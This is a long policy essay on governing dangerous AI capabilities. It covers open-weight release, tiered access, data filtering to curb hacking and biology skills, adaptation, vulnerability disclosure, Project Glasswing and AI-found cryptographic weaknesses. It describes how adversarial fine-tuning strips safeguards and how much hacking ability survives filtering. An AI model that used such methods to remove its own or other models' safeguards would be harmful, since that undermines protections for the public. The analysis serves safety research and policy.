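The signatories' comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it looks. When Drupal's volunteers learn of a security hole, they prepare a fix in private and then tell site owners to upgrade. Site owners have good reason to upgrade because the hole exposes them, but someone who uses a model to attack others has no reason to install a safer version. Openness therefore does much more to correct faults that hurt the user than faults that hurt other people.

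Buytaert supports open weights but accepts that the irreversibility of a release could sometimes justify blocking it. He argues that a government should do so only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes ordinary fraud. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected one to eventually.

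The ban reportedly under discussion would fail Buytaert's second condition because the weights would still be available worldwide. Amodei observes that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would prefer mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and acknowledges that these tests would have to be global and include China. The most prominent company that refused to sign therefore agreed with the signatories about the proposed ban.

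### Releasing weights in tiers

Several researchers have looked for rules that would keep most models open and restrict only the most dangerous. Özcan and colleagues propose that openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models would remain freely downloadable, including already released models that a credible standard would rate as low-risk. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but was valuable to science, its developer would offer the weights only to researchers with verified credentials, much as UK Biobank vets scientists who want to use its medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that gives them no access to the weights.

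Toh and Jain propose dividing all AI systems into three tiers. The first is for learning, with deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously. The second is for research, business and development, with identity checks and monitoring that become stricter as capability rises. The third contains frontier systems, which only vetted organisations may use, and only on the provider's computers.

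They place a system by rating it from 1 to 3 on four measures: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Even a moderately capable model would therefore go into the third tier if it could act for long periods without supervision. Calling a powerful model educational would not lower its tier.

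One of the safety criteria is whether a model's safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning, meaning deliberate retraining to remove them. If they do not, the model gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence. Testers can check this before release by retraining a copy of the model as an attacker would, then repeating the tests for dangerous capabilities. The result depends on how much data and computing power they use, and a model that withstands $200 worth of retraining may not withstand $20,000 worth, so a useful standard would have to specify a budget.

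This test is the most practical part of the proposal. Toh and Jain also give a formula for how widely a system may be shared, but it shows only that access should narrow as risk grows and includes no values that a regulator could apply. "Frontier" is also a relative term, and it is unclear whether a system would move down a tier once better ones appeared. Under their rules, Kimi K3 would probably have belonged in the third tier, but its weights are already public. Toh and Jain accept that weights will leak and that some developers will publish regardless, but they expect tiers to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive.

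Verified downloads have the weakness Solaiman identified, since one dishonest or careless researcher can release the file to everyone. They make the most sense when a leak would be regrettable but tolerable. For more dangerous models, a sandbox or hosted access limits what researchers can do but lets the developer cut off their access.

### What can be done before the weights go out

A developer that has decided to publish weights can still influence what they contain. Training a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or forget dangerous material is the easiest method, but other people can easily undo it. The alternative is to filter the training data to keep the model from learning the material.

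Moonshot tried a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it developed from Kimi K3 through further training and announced in October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. It removed both and kept the general programming material.

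The company then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. Given the source code and a short hint, each had to use recently disclosed flaws to break into software such as the Linux kernel. Within three attempts, the version without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the original K3 succeeded on 33.3%.

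The filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, so an attacker would still succeed about four times out of five. It cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Most of that improvement seems to have come from better general programming and problem-solving, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot told reporters it did not want its open weights to extend the frontier of cyber capability, a more modest aim than making the model harmless. By the company's own measurements, the cuts made a difference, because DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, below the unfiltered version of Moonshot's model and above the released one. But the principle compares each model with whatever is already available, so the "boiling frog" objection applies.

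Controlled studies have found much larger effects. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained language models on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology. The models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and their general abilities did not suffer. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens from the training data reduced the unwanted ability as much as removing whole documents, and did less harm to other abilities. The effect of filtering grew with the size of the model, and the largest models needed 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the same amount about medicine.

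Developers can strengthen data filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the main training data and also periodically adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting such text. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data as with filtering alone to bring the one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one on medical papers.

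These results don't contradict Moonshot's, because the experiments differed in timing and subject. The researchers filtered the data from the start of training, while Moonshot started from K3, which had already been through its main training, and removed data only in the later stages. Much of what someone needs to know about a pathogen is factual and appears in recognisable texts, so a filter can find it. Hacking, however, draws on the same skills as writing and debugging software, which no filter could remove without ruining the model's ability to program.

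The tests also differ. Moonshot gave its model the source code and a hint and asked it to complete a task, whereas the controlled studies mostly measured what a model had learned. Filtering helps less when the missing information is easy to supply, and the *Deep Ignorance* models could still use dangerous facts included in the prompt. Finally, Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, less than a thousandth as many as K3, so nobody knows whether the trend they found holds at K3's size.

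The evidence so far supports filtering training data to limit the spread of specialised knowledge, especially in biology, but gives little reason to rely on it against hacking. Filtering has limits even in biology. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on the missing genomes improved some of the model's dual-use abilities.

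Filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate researchers need. A company that wants one version of a model for the public and another for vetted laboratories would have to pay for two full training runs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to produce both versions in one run. The developer directs what the model learns about a sensitive subject into a separate module that can later be deleted. With the module removed, the models nearly matched models trained on filtered data. A company could publish the weights without the module and host the complete model for trusted users, which would make tiered release considerably cheaper.

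Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same with-and-without comparison that Moonshot did. That would be a reasonable norm for open-weight releases, but the comparison shows only what the model can do as released. Developers should also report how much data and computing power it takes to restore the missing ability, since anyone who downloads the weights can try.

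## Preparing for capabilities that cannot be withheld

After Moonshot tried to limit its model's hacking skills, an attacker still succeeded about four times out of five. When people can download a capability, or soon will be able to, governments and businesses can still try to reduce the harm from it by changing other parts of society. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation. It takes as given that the capability exists and that certain people have it.

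### Restricting a capability or adapting to it

Bernardi and colleagues describe AI harm as a chain of five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it in a way that could do damage, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three through what they call avoidance, defence and remedy.

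In the running example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing emails to employees of a weapons company. Each email is tailored to trick its recipient into giving away access to the company's computers. The model's developer could restrict this capability by training the model to refuse such requests, or by offering the model only through an API and closing the accounts of people who abuse it. The other measures assume that the criminal has a model that will write the emails.

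Avoidance makes the attack harder or less attractive to attempt. The company can make its staff's names and contact details harder to find, and the state can credibly threaten punishment. Bernardi and colleagues count penalties as avoidance, even though courts impose them after the crime, because penalties discourage future attackers.

The aim of defence is to make the emails fail once the criminal sends them. The company can install software that flags the emails and train its staff to recognise them. It can also let only a few employees open the most sensitive files, and require them to get a colleague's approval each time.

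Remedy limits the damage if the criminal gets in and sells the designs to a foreign government. If the company has planted false documents among the real ones, the buyer can't be sure which to trust. Copying a weapon also usually takes know-how that nobody has written down, so the company's government can try to give the company's engineers little reason to work for the buyer.

One reason for adaptation is that restrictions get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule that applies above a fixed level of capability therefore covers more developers every year, including smaller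 ones, and might one day cover individuals. Restrictions also hinder good uses, such as vaccine research.

Developers pay to restrict their models, but the cost of adaptation falls mostly on others, since every hospital, bank and school has to pay for its own defences. Adaptation can also be slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm, and they worry that some damage from AI could become irreversible before anyone responds. They offer their framework as a way to generate ideas and do not claim that the measures in their examples would work.

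### Using the lead time to build defences

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the lead time when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She argues against trying to contain dangerous capabilities indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and relying on safeguards.

She bases her argument on a distinction between two policy targets. A government that wants to know who can build the world's most powerful model can watch for enormous computing clusters, because the best model at any time needs one. Most misuse, however, involves a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. A government worried about that has a much harder job, because the cost of reproducing a capability falls quickly once someone has achieved it.

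Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls have been very demanding even without this problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* lists an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation among the things they required, and attributes what success the controls had to the physical bottleneck of enriched uranium.

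Toner supports short delays before a capability becomes widely available because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting defenders start earlier. For cybersecurity, she suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building the best new models into defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Many companies now reason similarly. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 others warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

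A few months may be enough to fix a piece of software, but probably not to prepare for an engineered pathogen. As Dario Amodei argued in the dispute over open weights, an attacker might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years. Pfizer and BioNTech developed their COVID-19 vaccine exceptionally fast, but its first authorisation still came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which is longer than any of the recent estimates of the lead time. The vaccine then had to reach billions of people.

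Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too hard, and that attacks could then do huge damage. Her partial answer for biology is measures that work against many pathogens, so that nobody has to identify the threat first. These include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. She thought it was already time to start for known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create them.

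Screening and stockpiles could be ready fairly soon, but broad vaccines need long research. This makes the case for restricting access stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, even if the restriction holds for only a year or two. Toner also excludes the risk that AI systems escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

### Releasing early so that society can adjust

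Some developers argue that releasing models helps prepare society. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this case in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). If a company releases gradually more capable systems, people and institutions can see what each one does, and governments can write rules while the stakes are still fairly low. The company also learns from real use. Altman thought this was safer than developing a very powerful system in private and then releasing it suddenly.

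Bernardi and colleagues also recommend releasing systems in stages, but they want a developer to widen access to a single system slowly, so that society can prepare before everyone has it. In Altman's version, the public may get each new system quickly, and the weaker systems serve as a warning of stronger ones to come.

Altman's argument has some merit, because many effects appear only in public use. Teachers began to redesign homework within months of ChatGPT's release, and European legislators reworked their draft AI Act to deal more fully with general-purpose models. A research paper probably wouldn't have prompted either change so quickly.

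Critics object that this amounts to testing products on the public. Drug companies have to run trials with people who have agreed to take part, whereas few people who open a chatbot think of themselves as test subjects. A release can also harm people who never use the product, such as a woman whose face someone puts into a fake sexual image. Bernardi and colleagues also compare AI with medicine when they suggest that regulators could limit automated decisions in high-stakes fields until the systems have proved trustworthy. Developers have a reason to overrate the public benefit of a release because they earn money from it. And if every release pushes competitors to hurry, society has less time to adjust to the next one.

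The argument also assumes that each model is only a little more capable than the last. Claude Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump in hacking ability, and Anthropic did not offer it to the public. OpenAI has since chosen a compromise, planning in September 2026 to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Early release makes most sense for harms that build up slowly and that a company can reverse, like a chatbot's habit of flattering its users, and much less sense when the first serious misuse could kill many people.

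### How software security settled its disclosure norms

Security researchers faced a similar problem long before chatbots. When someone finds a flaw in a program that already runs on millions of computers, publicizing it helps attackers, but keeping it secret leaves it open to the next person who finds it. The norms for disclosing these flaws developed while the software was in use, which makes them a helpful precedent.

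In 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet, and the US Defense Department responded by funding CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT reported flaws to software makers in private and generally published nothing until a fix was ready. Many researchers came to think this let companies ignore problems for months or years, since their customers didn't know about them. From 1993 some of these researchers published flaws in full on a mailing list called Bugtraq, often with working attack code. They argued that publicity forced companies to act and let system administrators protect themselves in the meantime. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy" and blamed it for helping the people who wrote destructive worms.

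Under the eventual compromise, whoever finds a flaw tells the software maker privately, then publishes it after a fixed period whether or not a fix exists. CERT adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, with exceptions for unusual cases. Google's Project Zero, a research team that began work in 2014, gives companies 90 days. Since 2021 it has usually waited another 30 days after a timely fix before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the update. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the company gets seven days to fix it.

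No law had to impose these deadlines. Researchers could enforce them by publishing, and software makers knew that they would.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested whether this pressure works. It used records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to compare how quickly software makers released patches before and after disclosure. Disclosure multiplied the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment by nearly two and a half. For example, if an undisclosed flaw had a 2% chance of being patched each day, disclosure would raise that chance to about 5% and cut the average wait from 50 days to 20. Software makers also patched more severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than companies with closed code.

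The study covers when patches came out, not whether customers installed them or suffered fewer attacks. A patch can help attackers by showing them the flaw it fixes. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attacks on decoy computers and found that attacks jumped after a software maker patched a previously secret flaw. The experiment with GLM-5.3 and Firefox showed the same danger twenty years later, with a model doing the attacker's work.

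### Where the comparison with AI fails

A disclosure deadline works because one company is responsible for the flaw, can fix it and will look bad if it doesn't. A jailbreak of a hosted model fits this pattern fairly well, since the finder can warn the provider. But blocking one prompt often leaves the underlying weakness in place, so it is harder to tell when the provider has fixed the problem.

The pattern fits a dangerous capability much less well. If a model can break into hospital networks, the faults are in the hospitals' systems, and there may be none to fix in the model. Thousands of hospitals and their suppliers would have to act. Publishing the discovery puts little pressure on any one of them and tells attackers which model to use. If the weights are public, attackers can keep using the original model even after the developer releases a corrected version.

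Disclosure norms developed when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person days or weeks, so reports arrived slowly enough for someone to read them. AI has made the search much easier. It has also made secrecy less reliable, because anyone who runs a similar model on the same code may find the same flaw. That risk is a reason to shorten disclosure deadlines, but the people who write the fixes now have far more of them to write.

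### Project Glasswing

The largest test of using lead time for defence began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing with eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to secure important software with Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026). The model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. About 50 partners had access at first, and in June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By October, it had merged Glasswing with another access programme to form three tiers (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

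Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the project's first weeks, reports that by late May progress was limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, and no longer by how quickly the model could find them.

The number of flaws that have been fixed is disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger in November. Anthropic had marked only 217 of them, about 0.6%, as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells security services, also complains that the project leaves much of the checking to the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe real vulnerabilities.

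These figures leave out a large part of the project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis that checked VulnCheck's claims against Anthropic's data, notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. A flaw that Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own product and quietly fixes doesn't appear in the ledger. KIberblick considers some of VulnCheck's criticism justified and some of it a misreading of the numbers.

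Anthropic's own later figures are better but still low. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629, or about 12%. It is unclear how this count relates to the 37,966 findings. Even at 12%, most known open-source flaws had no confirmed patch almost eight months after the launch. Meanwhile, GLM-5.3, which also has strong hacking abilities, had been available to download since August.

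Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027. If the period starts when a maintainer receives the report, it will be a third as long as Project Zero's. A shorter period makes sense if attackers can soon find the same flaws themselves. Arora and colleagues studied software makers that could work faster under pressure, but a volunteer with hundreds of unread reports may not be able to. The main effect of a short deadline would then be to make unfixed flaws public. Developers who report AI-found flaws in bulk could reduce this risk by checking each flaw first, including a tested patch, or paying for maintainers' time.

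### The weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and most other internet traffic with mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. A weakness in the mathematics is harder to fix than a flaw in one program, because everyone who uses the method has to replace it. Governments and companies were already moving to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

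Anthropic has published some of the cryptographic weaknesses its models have found. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. The attacks did not affect any system in use. On 30 November, the company published a theoretical attack on some of the new post-quantum standards, and independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Publishing such results carries little immediate risk and lets other researchers check them.

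Anthropic and OpenAI treated another set of discoveries very differently. While testing unreleased models, each company found weaknesses in cryptography used on the internet and reported them privately to the US government. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the notice, which mentioned the companies' disclosures without describing them. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other US government bodies said the same day that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

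The two messages were consistent but hard to interpret together. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to work out how serious the threat was, while the price of Bitcoin plunged and shares in security companies soared. The partial disclosure worried people but didn't give outsiders enough information to judge the danger.

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. VandeHei (2026) also reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had asked for a pause, and that it was unclear whether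 every company had agreed. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a request.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, opposed slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that people trust a cryptographic method because it has survived many attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. She still welcomes care over when and how to disclose a dangerous discovery, and closer coordination between companies, security agencies and cryptographers. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument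 is common among cryptographers.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) cited Goldwasser and made the same case for continuing to test models. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and were no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They announced no pause, but were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

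Goldwasser's distinction is sound as long as the companies can keep a discovery secret. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Stolen research could help an attacker even if the companies never published it. A pause would reduce that risk, but defenders would then know less if a rival made the same discovery independently. Which danger is greater depends on how well the companies guard their results and how close others are to reaching them, and the public has little evidence about either.

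Unlike with software flaws, there is also no public deadline for disclosure in this case. The companies and the government decide privately what to reveal and when, so no outsider can press them by threatening to publish. They have good reason for secrecy, because replacing cryptography everywhere takes years. The nearest thing to a deadline is the schedule for moving to the new methods. Otto reports that the US government has moved its date from 2035 to 2030 and that Google aims for 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

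Faster migration protects only future messages. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can decrypt it, and nobody can re-encrypt the copies they hold.

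## Deciding who sets the rule

Few people who rely on encryption had any say in what they learned about its new weaknesses, and few could have judged the mathematics. Most norms for AI raise a similar problem, because the people with the best claim to decide often lack the knowledge to do so, and those who know a model best often profit from it.

### Comparing the candidates

The table roughly compares seven possible rule-setters. "Independence" means independence from the companies that profit from AI, and "legitimacy" means how far the people affected would accept the rule-setter's right to decide.

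| Rule-setter | Technical knowledge | Independence | Legitimacy | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | Very high for its own models | Low | Low | Days or weeks | Its own models, in every country it serves |
| Industry group | High | Low | Low | Months | Its members |
| Research community | High, but with little access to closed models | Medium | Medium | Months or years | People who want to publish or need access |
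| Standards body | High | Medium | Medium | Years | Anyone who adopts the standard |
| National government | Uneven | High, unless industry captures it | High at home | Usually years | Companies that do business in the country |
| International body | Uneven | Medium | High among governments | Years | Worldwide, if governments comply |
| The public | Low at first, better after a briefing | High | High, if the selection is fair | Months | None without a company or government to act |

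If every member of an industry group adopts the same restriction, none of them loses customers to another by following it. But the members have to agree on the rule, so it may require only what the least willing member would accept. Large members may also favour requirements that smaller competitors can't afford.

Researchers can influence their colleagues through peer review, reputation, or joint statements, such as the declarations mathematicians made in 2026 about AI in their field. They have little influence over a company that doesn't need to publish. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization can turn a vague expectation into something measurable. But companies employ many of the experts on their committees, and a standard can take years to write, while open-weight models catch up in months.

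International bodies include the most countries but have the least power to enforce a rule. In July 2026 the United Nations held the first Geneva session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is a place for discussion and cannot bind anyone. Brookings describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states, alongside companies, academics and civil society.

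### Developers as rule-setters

A developer sees how people use its models, has the results of its own tests, and may know months before the public what the next model can do. It can also quickly change a rule that works badly, which is useful because the technology's effects often appear only in use. Developers can't avoid setting norms anyway, because whoever trains a chatbot has to decide how it will answer a question about suicide or abortion, whether or not any law covers the subject.

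Publishing these decisions makes them easier to criticise. In January 2026 Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training and treats as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. The company argues that publishing the document helps readers tell which of Claude's behaviours it intended, make informed choices and give useful feedback.

However, a company that writes its own rules can also rewrite them. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz first asks how and when Anthropic will amend the document. OpenAI has already loosened its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The company had once promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025, it said it would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already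 released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

The exception for rivals follows the logic of marginal risk, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether the rival's model was similar enough, when waiting would cost it money. The change is a strong argument against leaving the most serious risks to developers alone, but a weaker one against letting them decide how a chatbot should phrase a refusal, since a mistake there is easy to correct.

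### Governments as rule-setters

Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. A government can also bind companies that would never adopt a rule voluntarily, force them to disclose information, and protect people who aren't their customers.

The main objection to having governments set the rules is that officials often lack expertise. AI companies can pay specialists far more than a ministry can, and officials depend on the companies for much of what they know about unreleased models. Governments have tried to gain expertise by setting up testing bodies such as AISI or bringing in outsiders, as the European Union did when it asked independent experts to lead the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Legislation is also slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024.

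Dependence on industry can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. This can happen without bribery, because officials may hear mostly from the companies, adopt their view of what is practical and hope to work for them later. A captured regulator may write weak rules, or strict ones that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

Governments also have interests of their own. The NSA, for example, may benefit from keeping a weakness in foreign codes secret even when the public would be safer knowing about it. Secrecy is sometimes necessary, but it prevents voters from judging whether officials have used their power well, and much of the legitimacy of government rules depends on voters being able to do so.

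Elected governments have a stronger claim than developers to decide how much risk the public should bear, but developers know more about how to reduce it. Neither should be the only judge of whether the result is good enough.

### A review board for model releases

In May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and two other Stanford researchers proposed in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* that developers and outsiders work out release norms together for foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. At the time, some developers were publishing their models' weights, others offered only an API, and Google and DeepMind had released only papers about their largest models. The researchers did not expect everyone to agree on a policy, but they thought it would be a mistake for each developer to choose one independently.

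One proposal was for a review board to advise on giving outside researchers access to AI models. A developer would first announce which models were available and what research it most wanted. A researcher would then submit a proposal of two or three pages, stating the goals, the kind of access needed and how to manage any ethical or security risks. At least three board members, including the developer, would review it and could question the researcher or negotiate a different kind of access. The board would then recommend approving, rejecting or deferring the proposal.

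The developer would still make the final decision, but the wider community could see when it had ignored the board's advice. Liang and colleagues expected norms to emerge gradually from many such decisions, each about a particular researcher, model and purpose. This resembles how judges develop law case by case, and it avoids writing a general rule before anyone has experience of applying it.

They considered the board's membership especially important. A board dominated by developers would not deserve public trust, while one without them might be ineffective and out of touch with reality. They wanted members from universities, industry and civil society, and they wanted proceedings to be public unless there was a compelling reason to keep them confidential.

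The proposal does not seem to have led to a working board. It offered developers advice and help from researchers, but nothing required them to take part. The release of ChatGPT six months later then turned attention to public products, which the proposal did not cover. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers and vetted the applicants itself. Someone leaked the weights about a week later. A board might have chosen the recipients more carefully, but it could not have recovered the weights once they leaked.

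The idea may be more useful now for hosted models. In programmes such as Project Glasswing, a company decides which organisations may use a powerful model before everyone else. An outside board could review those choices and publish any disagreement, and the company could still cut off access.

### The Partnership on AI's publication norms

A related effort covered research papers as well as models. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, published a white paper with six recommendations for releasing research responsibly. It addressed them to individual researchers, leaders of research organisations, and conferences and journals.

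Partnership on AI tried to preserve the benefits of open science and thought researchers should usually publish as openly as possible. For riskier cases, it treated openness as a range of options. Researchers could, for example, describe an idea without releasing the trained model, or share the model only with people they trusted. They could also delay publication until they had reduced the danger, announce a date in advance so that others could prepare, or wait for an outside event, such as another group coming close to the same result.

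The project also aimed to get researchers to consider possible harm before publishing. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had begun requiring authors to consider the good and bad social effects of their work. But researchers rarely have training in risk assessment, and a published list of possible harms might give someone ideas for causing harm. Partnership on AI suggested a pool of security experts, social scientists and representatives of affected communities who could advise researchers under confidentiality agreements.

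It also described how good intentions could fail without coordination. A company might delay a release to develop safeguards while a competitor launches a similar system without them. A conference that requires data sharing might reject a paper because its authors withheld dangerous data. And a company might use "responsible publication" as an excuse to protect its intellectual property. This last case is a form of capture, even without a regulator, because the company uses the language of the norm for its own purposes.

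Conferences and journals can reject a paper, so these norms have some force among academics. The norms have much less force among companies that announce a model in a blog post and don't publish the technical details.

### A constitution written by the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, asked Americans to write principles for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024) recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and location. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

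The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles could not fulfil, which left 275 statements.

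Huang and colleagues then looked for statements that people with different views could agree on. Software divided the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and each statement s received a score for group-aware consensus (GAC), the product of the two groups' rates of agreement:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

For example, if 95% of one group and 50% of the other agreed with a statement, it would score 0.475, while a statement with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at about 0.72. The first statement would therefore fail, even though about 72% of participants would support it if the groups were equal in size.

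*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers the process more democratic but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring reduces that problem only for a minority large and distinctive enough to form its own group. With just two groups, members of a small religious community would count as part of one or the other.

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, including accessibility for people with disabilities. It was also more likely than Anthropic's to describe what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

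Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. It was also more likely to answer factual questions that some people dispute. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it gave evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, and they left the models to resolve conflicts between principles.

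The experiment changed a product, but only slightly. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the company added one principle from the public process to Claude's constitution, which tells the model to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic says this reduced stereotyping. Most of the other principles were ones it had published in May 2023, before the experiment.

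### OpenAI's survey of a thousand people

In 2025, OpenAI tried a different method: it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States, to rank possible chatbot responses. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each and gave reasons. Participants had to read English but could write their reasons in their own language.

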